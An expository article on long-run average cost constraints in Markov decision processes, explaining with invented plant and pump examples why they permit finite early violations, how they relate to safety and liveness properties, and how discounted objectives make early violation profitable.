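# Long-run average cost constraints and the early violations they allow

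## What a long-run average cost constraint requires

In the mathematics of sequential decisions, a long-run average cost constraint sets a fixed limit on a controller's cost per step, averaged over an infinite run. Engineers and operations researchers use such constraints for systems with no natural end, such as a communication network that loses some messages, a warehouse that sometimes runs out of stock, or a plant that pollutes in some hours. Because the average covers infinitely many steps, no finite opening period can violate the constraint, however bad it is. Whether this is a serious defect depends on the system, so judging it requires a model of the system and then an exact definition of the constraint.

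### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a system moves between states in discrete steps. At each step, a controller observes the current state and chooses one of the actions available there. The state and action determine what the step earns, what it costs, and the probabilities of the next state. Given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect where the system goes next. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their handbook on the subject, date MDPs to the 1950s. They explain that MDPs are hard because an action affects the future as well as immediate profit, so the action with the largest immediate profit may be a poor one.

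A policy is the controller's rule for picking actions. It may depend on the whole history of the run and on the time, and it may choose an action at random with set probabilities. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule, which may be randomized, at every step. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that never randomizes. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that writers do not agree on whether "stationary" rules out randomizing. In work on constraints, the term should allow it, because the best stationary policy often has to randomize.

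### A limit kept apart from the objective

The controller tries to earn as much reward per step as possible in the long run. Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward does not cap the cost, because the controller will still take a costly action all the time if it earns enough reward.

A constraint instead sorts policies into feasible and infeasible ones, and the objective ranks only the feasible ones. Staying far below the limit doesn't improve a policy's ranking, and a policy slightly above the limit is infeasible no matter how high its reward. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, mention limits on how often a system crashes and on the throughput of its parts. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, describes an inventory manager who minimizes total cost while keeping shortages under a given number.

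Take an invented plant that runs every hour in one of two modes.

| Mode | Cost per hour | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 1 | 2 |
| Clean | 0 | 1 |

The plant has a single state and two actions. The limit on its average cost, d, is 0.1, so in the long run it may run dirty for at most one hour in ten. Running clean forever is feasible and earns 1 an hour. Running dirty forever earns 2 an hour, but its average cost is 1, which is ten times the limit. A controller that runs dirty with probability 0.1 each hour, independently of earlier hours, has an average cost of 0.1 and an average reward of 1.1.

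No feasible policy has a long-run average reward above 1.1. In either mode, the hour's reward is exactly one more than its cost, so the average reward is one more than the average cost, which the constraint limits to 0.1. Of the only two deterministic policies, always clean earns less than 1.1 and always dirty breaks the limit.

### The running average and its upper limit

Write c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on for the costs of successive steps. After T steps the running average is their sum divided by T. The constraint says:

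lim sup (as T → ∞) of (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T ≤ d

The limit superior, or lim sup, is the highest level that the running average keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The limit inferior, or lim inf, is the lowest such level. If the running average settles to a single value, both equal that value. The lim sup is at most d exactly when, for every positive margin, there is a step, however late, after which the running average never exceeds d by more than that margin.

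Some controllers produce running averages that never settle, so the definition cannot simply use "limit". For example, the plant might run dirty for 1 hour, clean for 2, dirty for 4, clean for 8, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

| Block just finished | Hours so far | Dirty hours so far | Running average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour dirty | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 hours clean | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
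| 4 hours dirty | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 hours clean | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 hours dirty | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 hours clean | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 hours dirty | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each block is about as long as everything before it, so a single block can always change the average a lot. The running average swings forever between 1/3 and a peak that approaches 2/3, so its lim inf is 1/3 and its lim sup is 2/3.

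If the plant's limit is relaxed to d = 0.4, this controller satisfies a constraint on the lim inf but violates one on the lim sup. Failing the controller seems right, because late in the run the running average is above 0.4 in roughly 74 per cent of the hours of each dirty-clean cycle. A lim inf constraint only requires the average to come back down to the limit, or arbitrarily near it, again and again, whatever happens in between. Faster-growing blocks can widen the gap between the lim inf and the lim sup to its maximum. With block lengths of 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, where the multiplier rises by one each time, the newest block eventually becomes far longer than all the earlier ones combined. The average then swings nearly all the way between 0 and 1, so the controller satisfies a lim inf constraint for any positive d.

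Beutler and Ross therefore use the lim sup for cost and the lim inf for reward, which is the pessimistic reading of each. Kallenberg instead uses the lim inf for both, and read literally, his definition would count the doubling plant as meeting the constraint at d = 0.4. This does little harm in his case, because the averages converge for the optimal policies his algorithm constructs, so the two readings agree. They also agree for every stationary policy in a finite MDP, where Feinberg and Shwartz note that the long-run averages always exist. The choice can matter only for a controller that changes its behaviour over ever longer blocks.

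Some papers set a minimum instead of a maximum. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026), where the C stands for "constrained", a useful quantity g, between 0 and 1 at each step, must average at least b. Setting c = 1 − g and d = 1 − b turns this into a limit on average cost, so requiring at least 0.9 of hours to be clean is the same as allowing at most 0.1 to be dirty. The average here, as in Beutler and Ross, is taken over all the runs that chance could produce, while a different version of the constraint requires every run to comply.

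Using an average over an infinite run also needs to be justified against alternatives such as a discounted sum, which gives later steps less weight. Beutler and Ross argue that computers and communication systems handle so many jobs in a short time that discounting over their useful life is negligible, and that they reach equilibrium relatively quickly. The argument depends largely on that speed, because a system that settles slowly may spend most of its working life far from its long-run average.

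### What a stationary policy does in the long run

When the controller follows a stationary policy, the process is a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. In a finite chain, every state is either transient or recurrent. The process visits a transient state only finitely often. Recurrent states are grouped into classes, and once the process enters a class, it never leaves and visits every state in that class infinitely often.

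A second invented example illustrates the long-run average. A pump starts in the state "new" and moves to "working" after one hour. In each working hour it breaks down with probability 0.1, and in each hour under repair it is fixed with probability 0.5. "New" is transient because the pump never returns to it, while "working" and "under repair" form a recurrent class.

In the long run the pump must break down as often as it comes back from repair, so 0.1 times the share of hours spent working equals 0.5 times the share spent under repair. The pump therefore spends 5/6 of its hours working and 1/6 under repair. These shares are the chain's stationary distribution. If each hour under repair costs 1 and the other hours cost nothing, the long-run average cost is 1/6.

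In general, the long-run average cost is the sum of each state's cost multiplied by the long-run share of time spent in that state. *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* states this rule for rewards, and the formula for costs is the same. Transient states have a share of zero, so the pump could incur a cost of a million in its first hour and the average would still be 1/6.

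When a policy randomizes, one needs the share of steps that go to each pair of state and action. These shares are called state-action frequencies, and in a finite MDP they determine every long-run average cost. *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) extends this result to infinitely many states under extra conditions, and gives a counterexample to show why they are needed. In the counterexample, the process always moves from each state to the next and pays 1 at every step. Its average cost is 1, but every state has a long-run frequency of zero, so the frequencies do not determine the cost. This cannot happen with finitely many states, because the process cannot keep moving to new ones.

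### Four classes of MDP

The pump has one recurrent class. Other chains have several, and then the average depends on which class the run falls into. Theorists sort MDPs by whether this can happen and by whether the controller can get from one state to another:

- Unichain: every deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class, plus perhaps some transient states.
- Communicating: from any state the controller can reach any other, with positive probability, under some policy.
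- Weakly communicating: the controller can travel in this way within one closed set of states, and any states outside the set are transient under every stationary policy, as *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) puts the definition.
- Multichain: a policy may have several recurrent classes, so the average may depend on where the run starts and on luck.

These categories of MDP overlap. Every unichain MDP is weakly communicating, and so is every communicating one. Kallenberg describes a three-state model that is both communicating and multichain. The states lie in a row, and in each the controller can stay or move to a neighbour, so it can reach any state from any other. But the policy of always staying has three recurrent classes of one state each, with average rewards of 2, 3 and 4. Under that policy, a run that starts in one of the two lower-reward states stays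 there, although a better policy would move it to the state with reward 4.

Some authors use "multichain" for any MDP, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) does. The one-state plant is trivially unichain, but larger models can be hard to classify. Kallenberg notes that checking whether an MDP is communicating is easy, but checking whether it is unichain is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

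### Where the theory came from

Kallenberg takes chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite MDPs as the starting point for the study of constraints. Instead of searching over policies, Derman searched over long-run frequencies, which are the shares of steps that go to each state-action pair. The shares must add up to one, the flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the average cost must not exceed d. These conditions and the average reward are all linear in the shares, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

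For the plant, the unknowns are the share of hours spent in dirty mode and the share spent in clean mode. The program maximizes twice the dirty share plus the clean share, with the dirty share at most 0.1. The solution is a dirty share of 0.1 and a clean share of 0.9, which are also the probabilities with which the controller should pick each mode. The program has no variable for when the dirty hours occur during the run.

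Derman's method covered only a single recurrent class. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, removed that restriction by splitting a linear program into smaller pieces. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1984), in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, found that without the restriction, the best policy is in general randomized and not stationary.

One of Kallenberg's examples shows why. The reward comes only from a state that the system can never leave, and the constraint limits this state to at most half of the steps, on average over all runs. Under the best policy, 7/16 of the runs go there anyway. The remaining 9/16 start in another state, from which the controller can move them across. It should move exactly one ninth of those, to bring the total to a half, and it does this by tossing a weighted coin once, at the first step. A stationary policy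 would have to toss the same coin at every step, so every run would eventually cross.

Beutler and Ross assumed that one state is reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy, which guarantees a single recurrent class. They then subtracted λ times the cost from the reward and looked for the value of λ at which the constraint holds with equality. In the plant, a dirty hour is worth 2 − λ and a clean hour is worth 1. The controller always runs dirty when λ is below 1 and always runs clean when λ is above 1, and the two modes are equally good when λ is exactly 1.

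When two options tie, the controller can randomize between them, and choosing the dirty one one-tenth of the time brings the average cost to exactly 0.1. Beutler and Ross proved that in the main case, where the best unconstrained policy exceeds the limit and some other policy stays strictly below it, the optimum is either a deterministic policy or a biased coin toss between two deterministic policies. In a note added at the proof stage, they stated that the controller never needs to randomize in more than one state.

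Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, showed more generally that a unichain MDP with K average cost constraints has an optimal stationary policy that randomizes in at most K states. For a single constraint, he also showed that the controller can avoid randomizing by keeping track of time and rotating between actions. The plant's controller, for example, could run dirty every tenth hour and clean in the other nine.

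Altman (1999) collected this material in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about controllers that minimize one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. It is still a standard reference, and Yu and colleagues cite it for the basic model of safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to perform well within safety limits. Their own theorem extends the Lagrange multiplier method. In a finite, weakly communicating MDP, the right multiplier still yields the value of the best stationary policy that meets the constraint, even though the set of frequencies that stationary policies can achieve need not be convex. They leave open whether the same holds for multichain MDPs.

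## Why no finite stretch of violations counts

A prefix of an infinite run is its first N steps, for some finite N. A requirement on the run is prefix-independent if adding, removing or altering a prefix never changes whether the run meets it. The long-run average cost constraint is prefix-independent.

### The proof

Suppose the costs of two runs differ only in the first N steps, and let K be the sum of the absolute differences. Over any T ≥ N steps, the runs' total costs differ by at most K, so their running averages differ by at most K/T. Since K is fixed, this gap shrinks to zero as T grows. The running averages therefore have the same lim sup, so either both runs meet the limit d or neither does.

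Adding steps is slightly different, because it pushes every later step back. Suppose N steps with a total cost of C go in front of a run whose own first T steps cost S. The longer run then has an average after N + T steps of

(C + S) / (N + T) = C / (N + T) + (S / T) × T / (N + T)

As T grows, the first term goes to zero and the factor T/(N + T) goes to one, which leaves the average of the original run. The same calculation in reverse shows that removing steps doesn't change the long-run average either.

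The proof also works for the lim inf. It still works if each step's cost is its expected value over all possible runs instead of its value in a single run.

Many other requirements lack this property. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, separates it into two parts: a run that meets the requirement still meets it after its opening is removed, and it still meets it after a new opening is added in front. A threshold on the long-run average has both parts. "Never enter a bad state" has only the first, since a new opening might contain the bad state. "Reach the target at some point" has only the second, since the target might be in the opening that is removed. A threshold on the total has neither, because the opening always counts toward the total.

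### A thousand dirty hours

Suppose the invented plant, whose limit is 0.1, runs dirty for its first N hours and then for one hour in every ten. After T hours it has run dirty for N + 0.1(T − N) hours, so its running average is 0.1 + 0.9N/T. With N = 1,000, which is about six weeks, the average falls like this:

| Hours since the start | Dirty hours so far | Running average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.000 |
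| 2,000 | 1,100 | 0.550 |
| 10,000 | 1,900 | 0.190 |
| 90,000 | 9,900 | 0.110 |
| 900,000 | 90,900 | 0.101 |

The plant needs 90,000 hours, a little over ten years, to come within 0.01 of the limit. Coming within 0.001 takes about a century. Its running average never reaches the limit of 0.1 and is above it at every hour. The plant still satisfies the constraint, because the definition only requires the average to eventually stay within any given margin of the limit.

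The waiting time depends on the excess cost, which is the total cost minus the amount the limit allows over the same period. Here the excess is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The plant must wait 900/m hours to get within a margin m of the limit, so the wait grows in proportion to the length of the opening. The plant could eliminate the excess by running clean for 9,000 hours after the 1,000 dirty ones, which would bring its running average to exactly 0.1 at hour 10,000. The constraint doesn't require this, and in the example the excess stays at 900 forever.

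### Violations that never stop

Infinitely many violations can also leave the long-run average at zero, provided they become rare enough. Suppose the plant runs dirty only in the hours whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). By hour T there have been at most √T dirty hours, so the running average is at most 1/√T, which is 1 per cent after 10,000 hours and 0.1 per cent after a million. The average tends to zero, so the plant satisfies even a limit of d = 0, although the total number of dirty hours grows without bound. A limit of zero only requires the long-run frequency of dirty hours to be zero, so it does not ban them.

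The violations can even get longer over time. The plant could run dirty for k hours in a row starting at hour k³, which means hour 1, hours 8 and 9, hours 27 to 29, and so on. About T^(1/3) spells have begun by hour T, and their lengths add up to roughly half of T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives an average of about 1/(2T^(1/3)), which also tends to zero. At hour one million, the average is about 0.5 per cent and a spell of 100 dirty hours begins. At hour one billion, the average is about 0.05 per cent and a spell of 1,000 dirty hours begins. A plant would take over 100,000 years to reach that hour, but a computer that takes a million steps a second reaches its billionth step in under 17 minutes.

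Gaba notes that a run can meet a long-run objective and still behave badly over arbitrarily long finite segments. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a server that grants requests from several types of client. A constraint on the average over the whole run allows large swings in how the server treats each type, but the designer presumably wants no request to wait arbitrarily long. This is one reason for window constraints, which limit the average over stretches of bounded length.

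These examples rely on costs having an upper bound. If every cost lies between 0 and some maximum, changing the costs on any set of steps with frequency zero does not change the long-run average. This can fail when costs are unbounded. Suppose the cost at hour k² is k instead of 1, and all other hours cost nothing. Every cost is finite and the hours with nonzero cost still have frequency zero, but the total cost by hour T is about T/2, so the average tends to 1/2. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because it has finitely many state-action pairs and one of them has the highest cost.

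The patterns also need a controller that keeps track of time. Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, a run ends up in one recurrent class and spends a positive share of its steps in each state of that class. Any costly combination of state and action either stops occurring or raises the long-run average. A stationary policy therefore rules out the squares and the cubes, but a run can still pass through costly transient states before it reaches the recurrent class.

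### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who verify programs have long sorted requirements by whether a finite record can show that a run has broken them. Leslie Lamport informally described the two main kinds, safety (where it can) and liveness (where it cannot), in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness, treating a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it.

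A safety property requires that something bad never happen. Mutual exclusion, for example, requires that two processes never be in their critical sections, the parts of their code that need exclusive access, at the same time. If a run breaks a safety property, it has done so by some definite step, and no continuation can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as a program finishing. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

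The plant's average constraint is a liveness property because, whatever has happened so far, the plant could run clean from now on and its long-run average would be 0. The opposite requirement, that the average exceed 0.1, is also a liveness property, because the plant could run dirty from now on and its long-run average would be 1. So no finite record can refute or confirm the constraint.

Alpern and Schneider also define a stronger condition, absolute liveness, under which any run that satisfies the property still satisfies it when any finite opening is added before it. The average constraint meets this condition, by the proof above. A guarantee that every request eventually gets an answer fails it, because a run with no requests satisfies the guarantee but breaks it if an unanswered request is added at the start. The rest of the run would have to answer that request. Under the average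 constraint, 1,000 early dirty hours require nothing of later hours, and any future that would have complied without them still complies.

The main theorem of "Defining Liveness" states that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the average cost constraint, the safety part excludes no runs, because excluding even one would mean excluding every continuation of some finite record, and every finite record has a continuation that meets the constraint.

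The same ideas extend from yes-or-no properties to numerical ones. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) describes an imaginary "ghost monitor" that watches a run step by step and tracks which final values are still possible. The example is a system's average response time. At any point in the run, the next request might wait forever, which would make the average infinite. The system might also answer every later request immediately, which would bring the average down to zero, so the monitor can never rule out any value.

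Boker, Henzinger and colleagues prove in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) that every prefix-independent property is both live and "co-live", where co-liveness is the matching condition for claims that a value is at most some number. In the plant, this is because the final average depends only on what happens after the record ends, so every average from 0 to 1 remains possible after any record. In a discounted sum, by contrast, later steps carry less and less weight, so the range of possible totals narrows as the record grows. Boker and colleagues show that every wrong claim that the total is at least, or at most, a given number can be refuted from some finite record.

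### Monitoring and auditing

An auditor who finds a running average of 0.3 in ten years of the plant's logs cannot report a breach, because the constraint still holds if the plant has no violations from then on. The same is true after twenty years. Ten years of logs without a violation do not establish compliance either.

Allowing the monitor some error doesn't help much. Henzinger and colleagues define an approximate kind of safety with an error bound α. If a run's true value is below v, then at some finite point in the record, every value still possible must be below v + α. For the plant, values up to 1 remain possible forever, even when the true average is 0, so the smallest α that works is 1. A monitor with that much tolerance can report only that the average is between 0 and 1, which was already known before the plant started.

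An auditor can do better by inspecting the controller. If the plant follows a known stationary policy, the auditor can compute its long-run average from the stationary distribution, without logs. If the policy is stationary but unknown, a long log gives good statistical evidence, because the observed frequencies approach the long-run shares of the recurrent class that the run has entered. But this inference assumes that the controller will keep behaving the same way, which the log can't show. For example, with a limit of 0.4, the plant that keeps doubling the length of its dirty and clean blocks passes an audit at the end of every clean block and fails one at the end of every dirty block.

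A regulator who wants to enforce a rule from logs alone has to limit something finite. "At most 876 dirty hours in a calendar year" allows a tenth of the hours in an ordinary year, and the 877th dirty hour proves a breach. The regulator can combine such a limit with a long-run average. Boker and colleagues analyse a requirement that assigns a run its average response time if every response takes at most n clock ticks, and 0 otherwise. The safety part checks the n-tick limit, and the liveness part tracks the average. A monitor can detect a violation of the limit when it happens, but it can't establish a violation of the average at any finite point in the run.

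### Four premises behind "early violations are allowed"

Prefix independence is a fact about sequences of costs. People usually draw a conclusion from it about controllers, which is that an average cost constraint permits any finite period of early violations. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The cost of every step is finite.
2. The run never ends.
3. After the violations, the controller can still keep the long-run average at or below d.
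4. The controller has to satisfy the long-run limit and nothing else.

If all four are true, the controller can violate the limit for N steps and then switch to a policy that complies from the state it has reached. By the proof above, the whole run then complies. "Permits" here means only that the constraint does not exclude such a policy. Whether a controller would choose it depends on the reward.

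Costs in finite MDPs are normally finite, and making them larger doesn't change the conclusion. If a dirty hour in the opening cost a million instead of 1, the plant's average would still come down, though it would take about a million times longer. Only an infinite cost blocks the argument. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes using infinite costs for systems with strict safety requirements. Any combination of state and action outside an allowed set carries an infinite penalty, so a policy with a finite expected cost must stay inside the set with probability one. The paper applies the penalty to a discounted sum, but a single infinite cost would also make an average infinite. The penalty is therefore a hard ban, since later good behavior can't average a violation away. A policy that satisfies the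 ban exists only for starting states from which the controller can keep the system inside the allowed set forever.

No real system runs forever. How much this matters depends on how long the system is likely to run. Reinhardt and colleagues show that discounting is a rough model of a finite life. If a process has probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, its chance of still running at step k is γᵏ, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step. For a process with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, they calculate a γ of about 0.999998.

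For the plant with 1,000 dirty opening hours, the same calculation gives an expected lifetime cost divided by expected lifetime of 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 0.1018. The plant would therefore fail a constraint based on its finite life, though by less than 2 per cent of the limit. If the dirty opening had lasted 100,000 hours, the result would be about 0.27. The infinite horizon is a good approximation only when the excess cost is small compared with the length of the deployment.

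Whether the controller can still comply afterwards depends on the system. The proof compares lists of costs, but in an MDP the opening actions also affect later states and therefore later costs. Gaba's definition accounts for this by considering only openings that the MDP could connect to the rest of the run. The plant has a single state, so it can always switch to clean mode and the premise holds. The premise fails when an early action leads to a state from which no policy can meet the limit.

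The designer controls whether the premise that no other requirement applies is true, and can make it false by adding a yearly cap or a window constraint. If the average is the only requirement, a controller's terrible early performance doesn't break the rule. The designer can object only that the rule failed to express what they wanted.

### The standard criticism and the reply

Theorists long ago made a similar complaint about the average as an objective to maximize. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes the average as the most studied criterion for MDPs without discounting and the easiest to criticize. The standard criticism is that it ignores improvements in any finite number of periods.

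Jonsson gives an example with two choices at the first step. One produces the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on forever. The other produces a reward of c, followed by the same sequence. Both have a long-run average of 1, so the first choice is optimal by this criterion even when c is enormous. The average also fails an axiom that most people would accept, which is that one stream of rewards is better than another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. Raising only the first reward makes a stream better but leaves its average unchanged. Jonsson adds that when the rewards stand for the welfare of successive generations, the average has traditionally been rejected as unfair, because the early generations could suffer any loss without affecting the ranking.

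Reinhardt and colleagues argue that policies that optimize only the long-run average are not very suitable in practice. Averaging makes a system's transients irrelevant, so the optimal policy is not unique, and the short-term costs that dominate most economic decisions don't count.

The criticism needs some adjustment before it applies to a constraint. An objective is supposed to rank policies, so it is defective if it doesn't rank an obviously better policy higher. A constraint isn't meant to rank the policies it allows, so the criticism has to be that it allows policies the designer would want to reject. This is harder to fix. Ties under an objective can be broken with a second criterion, such as bias optimality, which Reinhardt and colleagues describe and which compares policies by how far their summed costs depart from the long-run rate. But a tie-breaker for the objective doesn't tighten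 a separate limit on cost.

The defence of the average is that a finite loss is negligible per step over an infinite run. The plant's excess of 900 averages 0.01 an hour over ten years and 0.001 over a century, and the figure keeps falling. Someone who chose the average because they care about the long-run rate of cost has no reason to object to a finite excess, since it doesn't change that rate.

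Defenders can also point out that sharper criteria have problems too. The natural one is overtaking, under which a policy is optimal if its cumulative reward eventually catches up with that of any other policy and never again falls behind by more than a negligible amount. In Jonsson's example with c between 0 and 2, the first choice is ahead by 2 − c after every odd step and behind by c after every even one. Neither choice overtakes the other, so no optimal policy exists. Jonsson calls the average unselective and overtaking overselective.

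This second point is weaker than it looks, because average overtaking is a criterion in between. It uses the long-run average of the cumulative lead, which is 1 − c in the example, so it favours the first choice exactly when c is at most 1. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy under this criterion. So a theory of infinite runs does not have to leave out finite losses.

The remaining argument, about rates, is sound when the harm depends on the rate of violations. A network that drops one message in ten for a century is not noticeably worse for having dropped 900 more in its first weeks. But if the plant's pollutant stays in the river, the 900 extra dirty hours leave the same deposit however long the plant runs, and their share of the hourly average does not measure the damage they did.

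## What an optimizing controller does in the period the constraint ignores

An average cost constraint permits the plant's controller to pollute above the limit for its first thousand hours, but whether it does depends on what it maximizes. If it maximizes long-run average reward, those hours have no effect on its objective. If its objective weights early reward more than later reward, it can gain by violating the limit from the start and continuing for as long as possible.

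### An average reward leaves the opening to tie-breaking

Derman's linear program makes the controller's indifference easy to see. In a unichain MDP, let x(s,a) be the long-run share of steps in which the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. Write r(s,a) and c(s,a) for the reward and cost of such a step, and p(s′|s,a) for the probability that the next state is s′. The program chooses nonnegative shares to

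maximize Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s′,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′ (the balance equations)
- Σ x(s,a) = 1
- Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d

Sums without a subscript run over all state-action pairs. To turn a solution into a stationary policy, we divide x(s,a) by the total share of state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

The starting state doesn't appear in the program. If a state's total share is zero, finding its action requires dividing zero by zero, so the solution doesn't give one.

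Suppose the invented pump needs installing in its first hour, when it is "new". The operator can install it carefully at no cost or roughly at a cost of 1,000, and either way the pump is working an hour later. An hour under repair still costs 1, and the limit is 0.2. No state leads back to "new", so its balance equation is

x(new, careful) + x(new, rough) = 0

Both shares are therefore zero, so the cost constraint, 1,000 × x(new, rough) + x(repair) ≤ 0.2, reduces to 1/6 ≤ 0.2. A programmer has to fill in the missing action somehow, perhaps by taking the first one on the list.

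In a unichain MDP, the controller's actions in transient states don't affect the long-run averages, because the run ends up in the same recurrent class regardless. The linear program for a multichain MDP needs a second set of variables to account for where runs start, but the cost constraint still involves only x, the long-run state-action frequencies.

Lewis and Puterman's *Bias Optimality* gives a two-state example of such a tie. The first action earns either 100 or 1, and every later step earns 1, so both choices have a long-run average of 1.

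Theorists usually break such ties with the bias, measured here in rewards instead of costs. Zhu and Prieto-Rumeau (2008) describe it geometrically in *Bias and Overtaking Optimality for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*. Under their assumptions, a stationary policy's expected total reward approaches a straight line over time. Its slope is the average reward, and its height at time zero is the bias. In Lewis and Puterman's example, the totals after T steps are T + 99 and T, so the lines are parallel and the first is 99 higher.

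Some algorithms include this second comparison. *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) describes policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy, as first finding the best average and then improving the bias by adjusting the actions in transient states.

With a cost constraint, however, breaking ties by reward can make early violations more likely. If rough installation earns 5 more than careful installation, a controller that compares reward biases will install the pump roughly and incur the cost of 1,000. If it broke the tie by cost instead, it would install the pump carefully.

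Neither tie-breaker gives the plant a best policy if the controller may change its behaviour over time. Running dirty for the first N hours, and for one hour in ten after that, adds 0.9N to the total reward without changing the average, so if ties are broken by reward, a longer dirty period is always better. Running clean for the first N hours instead lowers the total cost by 0.1N, so if ties are broken by cost, a longer clean period is always better.

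Because a long-run average constraint ignores early costs, it is useful when the controller has to learn how the system works. Altman and Shwartz show that, under their conditions, average costs depend only on the limits of the conditional frequencies, meaning the share of visits to each state on which the controller takes each action. A controller can therefore estimate unknown probabilities while it runs, make mistakes early on, and still achieve the optimal average under the constraints. Its early violations happen because it doesn't yet have accurate estimates, and prolonging them has no benefit.

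### A discounted reward makes it profitable to violate first

Many controllers have objectives that depend on when rewards arrive. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Mixed Criteria* that a designer may measure a system's performance by its long-run average and its earnings by a discounted sum, since money now is worth more than money later. The plant's owner might measure profit by a discounted sum and pollution by a long-run average.

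Suppose the reward k hours after the start has weight γᵏ, and the long-run average cost must still be at most 0.1. The controller can run dirty for N hours and then, in every later hour, run dirty with probability 0.1. This policy satisfies the constraint for every N. Its expected discounted reward is

2(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) + 1.1γᴺ/(1 − γ) = (2 − 0.9γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

This rises with N towards 2/(1 − γ), which is what the plant would earn by running dirty forever. With γ = 0.99 that maximum is 200:

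| Dirty hours at the start (N) | Expected discounted reward | Hours until the expected running average is within 0.01 of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.000 | 0 |
| 10 | 118.606 | 900 |
| 100 | 167.057 | 9,000 |
| 500 | 199.409 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 199.996 | 90,000 |

No feasible policy earns the full 200. Running clean for an hour, k hours after the start, reduces the total by γᵏ, so only a plant that never runs clean earns the maximum, and its average cost of 1 violates the constraint. The supremum, the least upper bound on what feasible policies can earn, is 200 with or without the constraint. Every feasible policy is therefore worse than some other feasible policy, and the problem has no optimum.

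The same argument applies to any finite MDP in which the controller can still meet the limit from every state it might reach. The controller follows the best unconstrained policy for N steps and then switches to a compliant one. If the rewards of any two steps differ by at most R, switching loses at most γᴺR/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, which shrinks to zero as N grows. An optimal policy for the constrained problem exists only if one of the unconstrained optima meets the limit.

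Making the controller more patient doesn't solve the problem. If γ is read as the plant's chance of surviving each hour, γ = 0.999998 gives it a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. A policy that runs dirty and then switches to compliance must run dirty for more than 200 years to get within 1 per cent of the supremum, and the plant has about a 98 per cent chance of closing before the switch. Any other policy within 1 per cent of the supremum must also run dirty for at least 98 per cent of the hours, weighted by the discount.

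A finite-horizon reward also removes the technical problem of having no optimal policy. A controller that maximizes its total reward over the first H hours can run dirty for all of them and begin complying at hour H + 1. This earns the maximum of 2H and satisfies the long-run constraint, so the constraint has no effect during the hours that determine the reward.

### Published results on mixed criteria

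*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proves that an optimal policy may not exist in a closely related problem, where an agent minimizes a discounted cost but must reach a target with the highest possible probability. In the paper's example, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1, and the target can be reached with certainty. The agent can always lower its discounted cost by moving later, but never moving violates the requirement, so no policy is optimal.

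Requiring the agent to reach the target with probability 1 is equivalent to a long-run average cost constraint. The agent can't leave the target once it gets there, so if each step outside the target has a separate cost of 1, a run that reaches the target has an average cost of 0 and a run that never does has an average of 1. The expected average is therefore the probability of never reaching the target, and the constraint is that it be at most 0.

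Free waiting simplifies the example, but Savas and colleagues note that an optimum can still fail to exist when waiting has a positive cost. If each step of waiting costs 0.1, waiting forever has a discounted cost of 0.1/(1 − β), where β is their discount factor. When β is below 0.9, this is less than the cost of moving at once, so the agent still prefers to delay. With a larger β, it moves immediately.

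Other researchers put both criteria into the objective as a weighted sum instead of constraining one. Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, combine a discounted reward with a long-run average and find that an optimal policy might not exist. They also show that randomized stationary policies can beat deterministic ones, and nonstationary policies can beat both. Their algorithm finds a policy within any chosen margin ε of the supremum, and Feinberg and Shwartz report that this policy becomes stationary after some step N.

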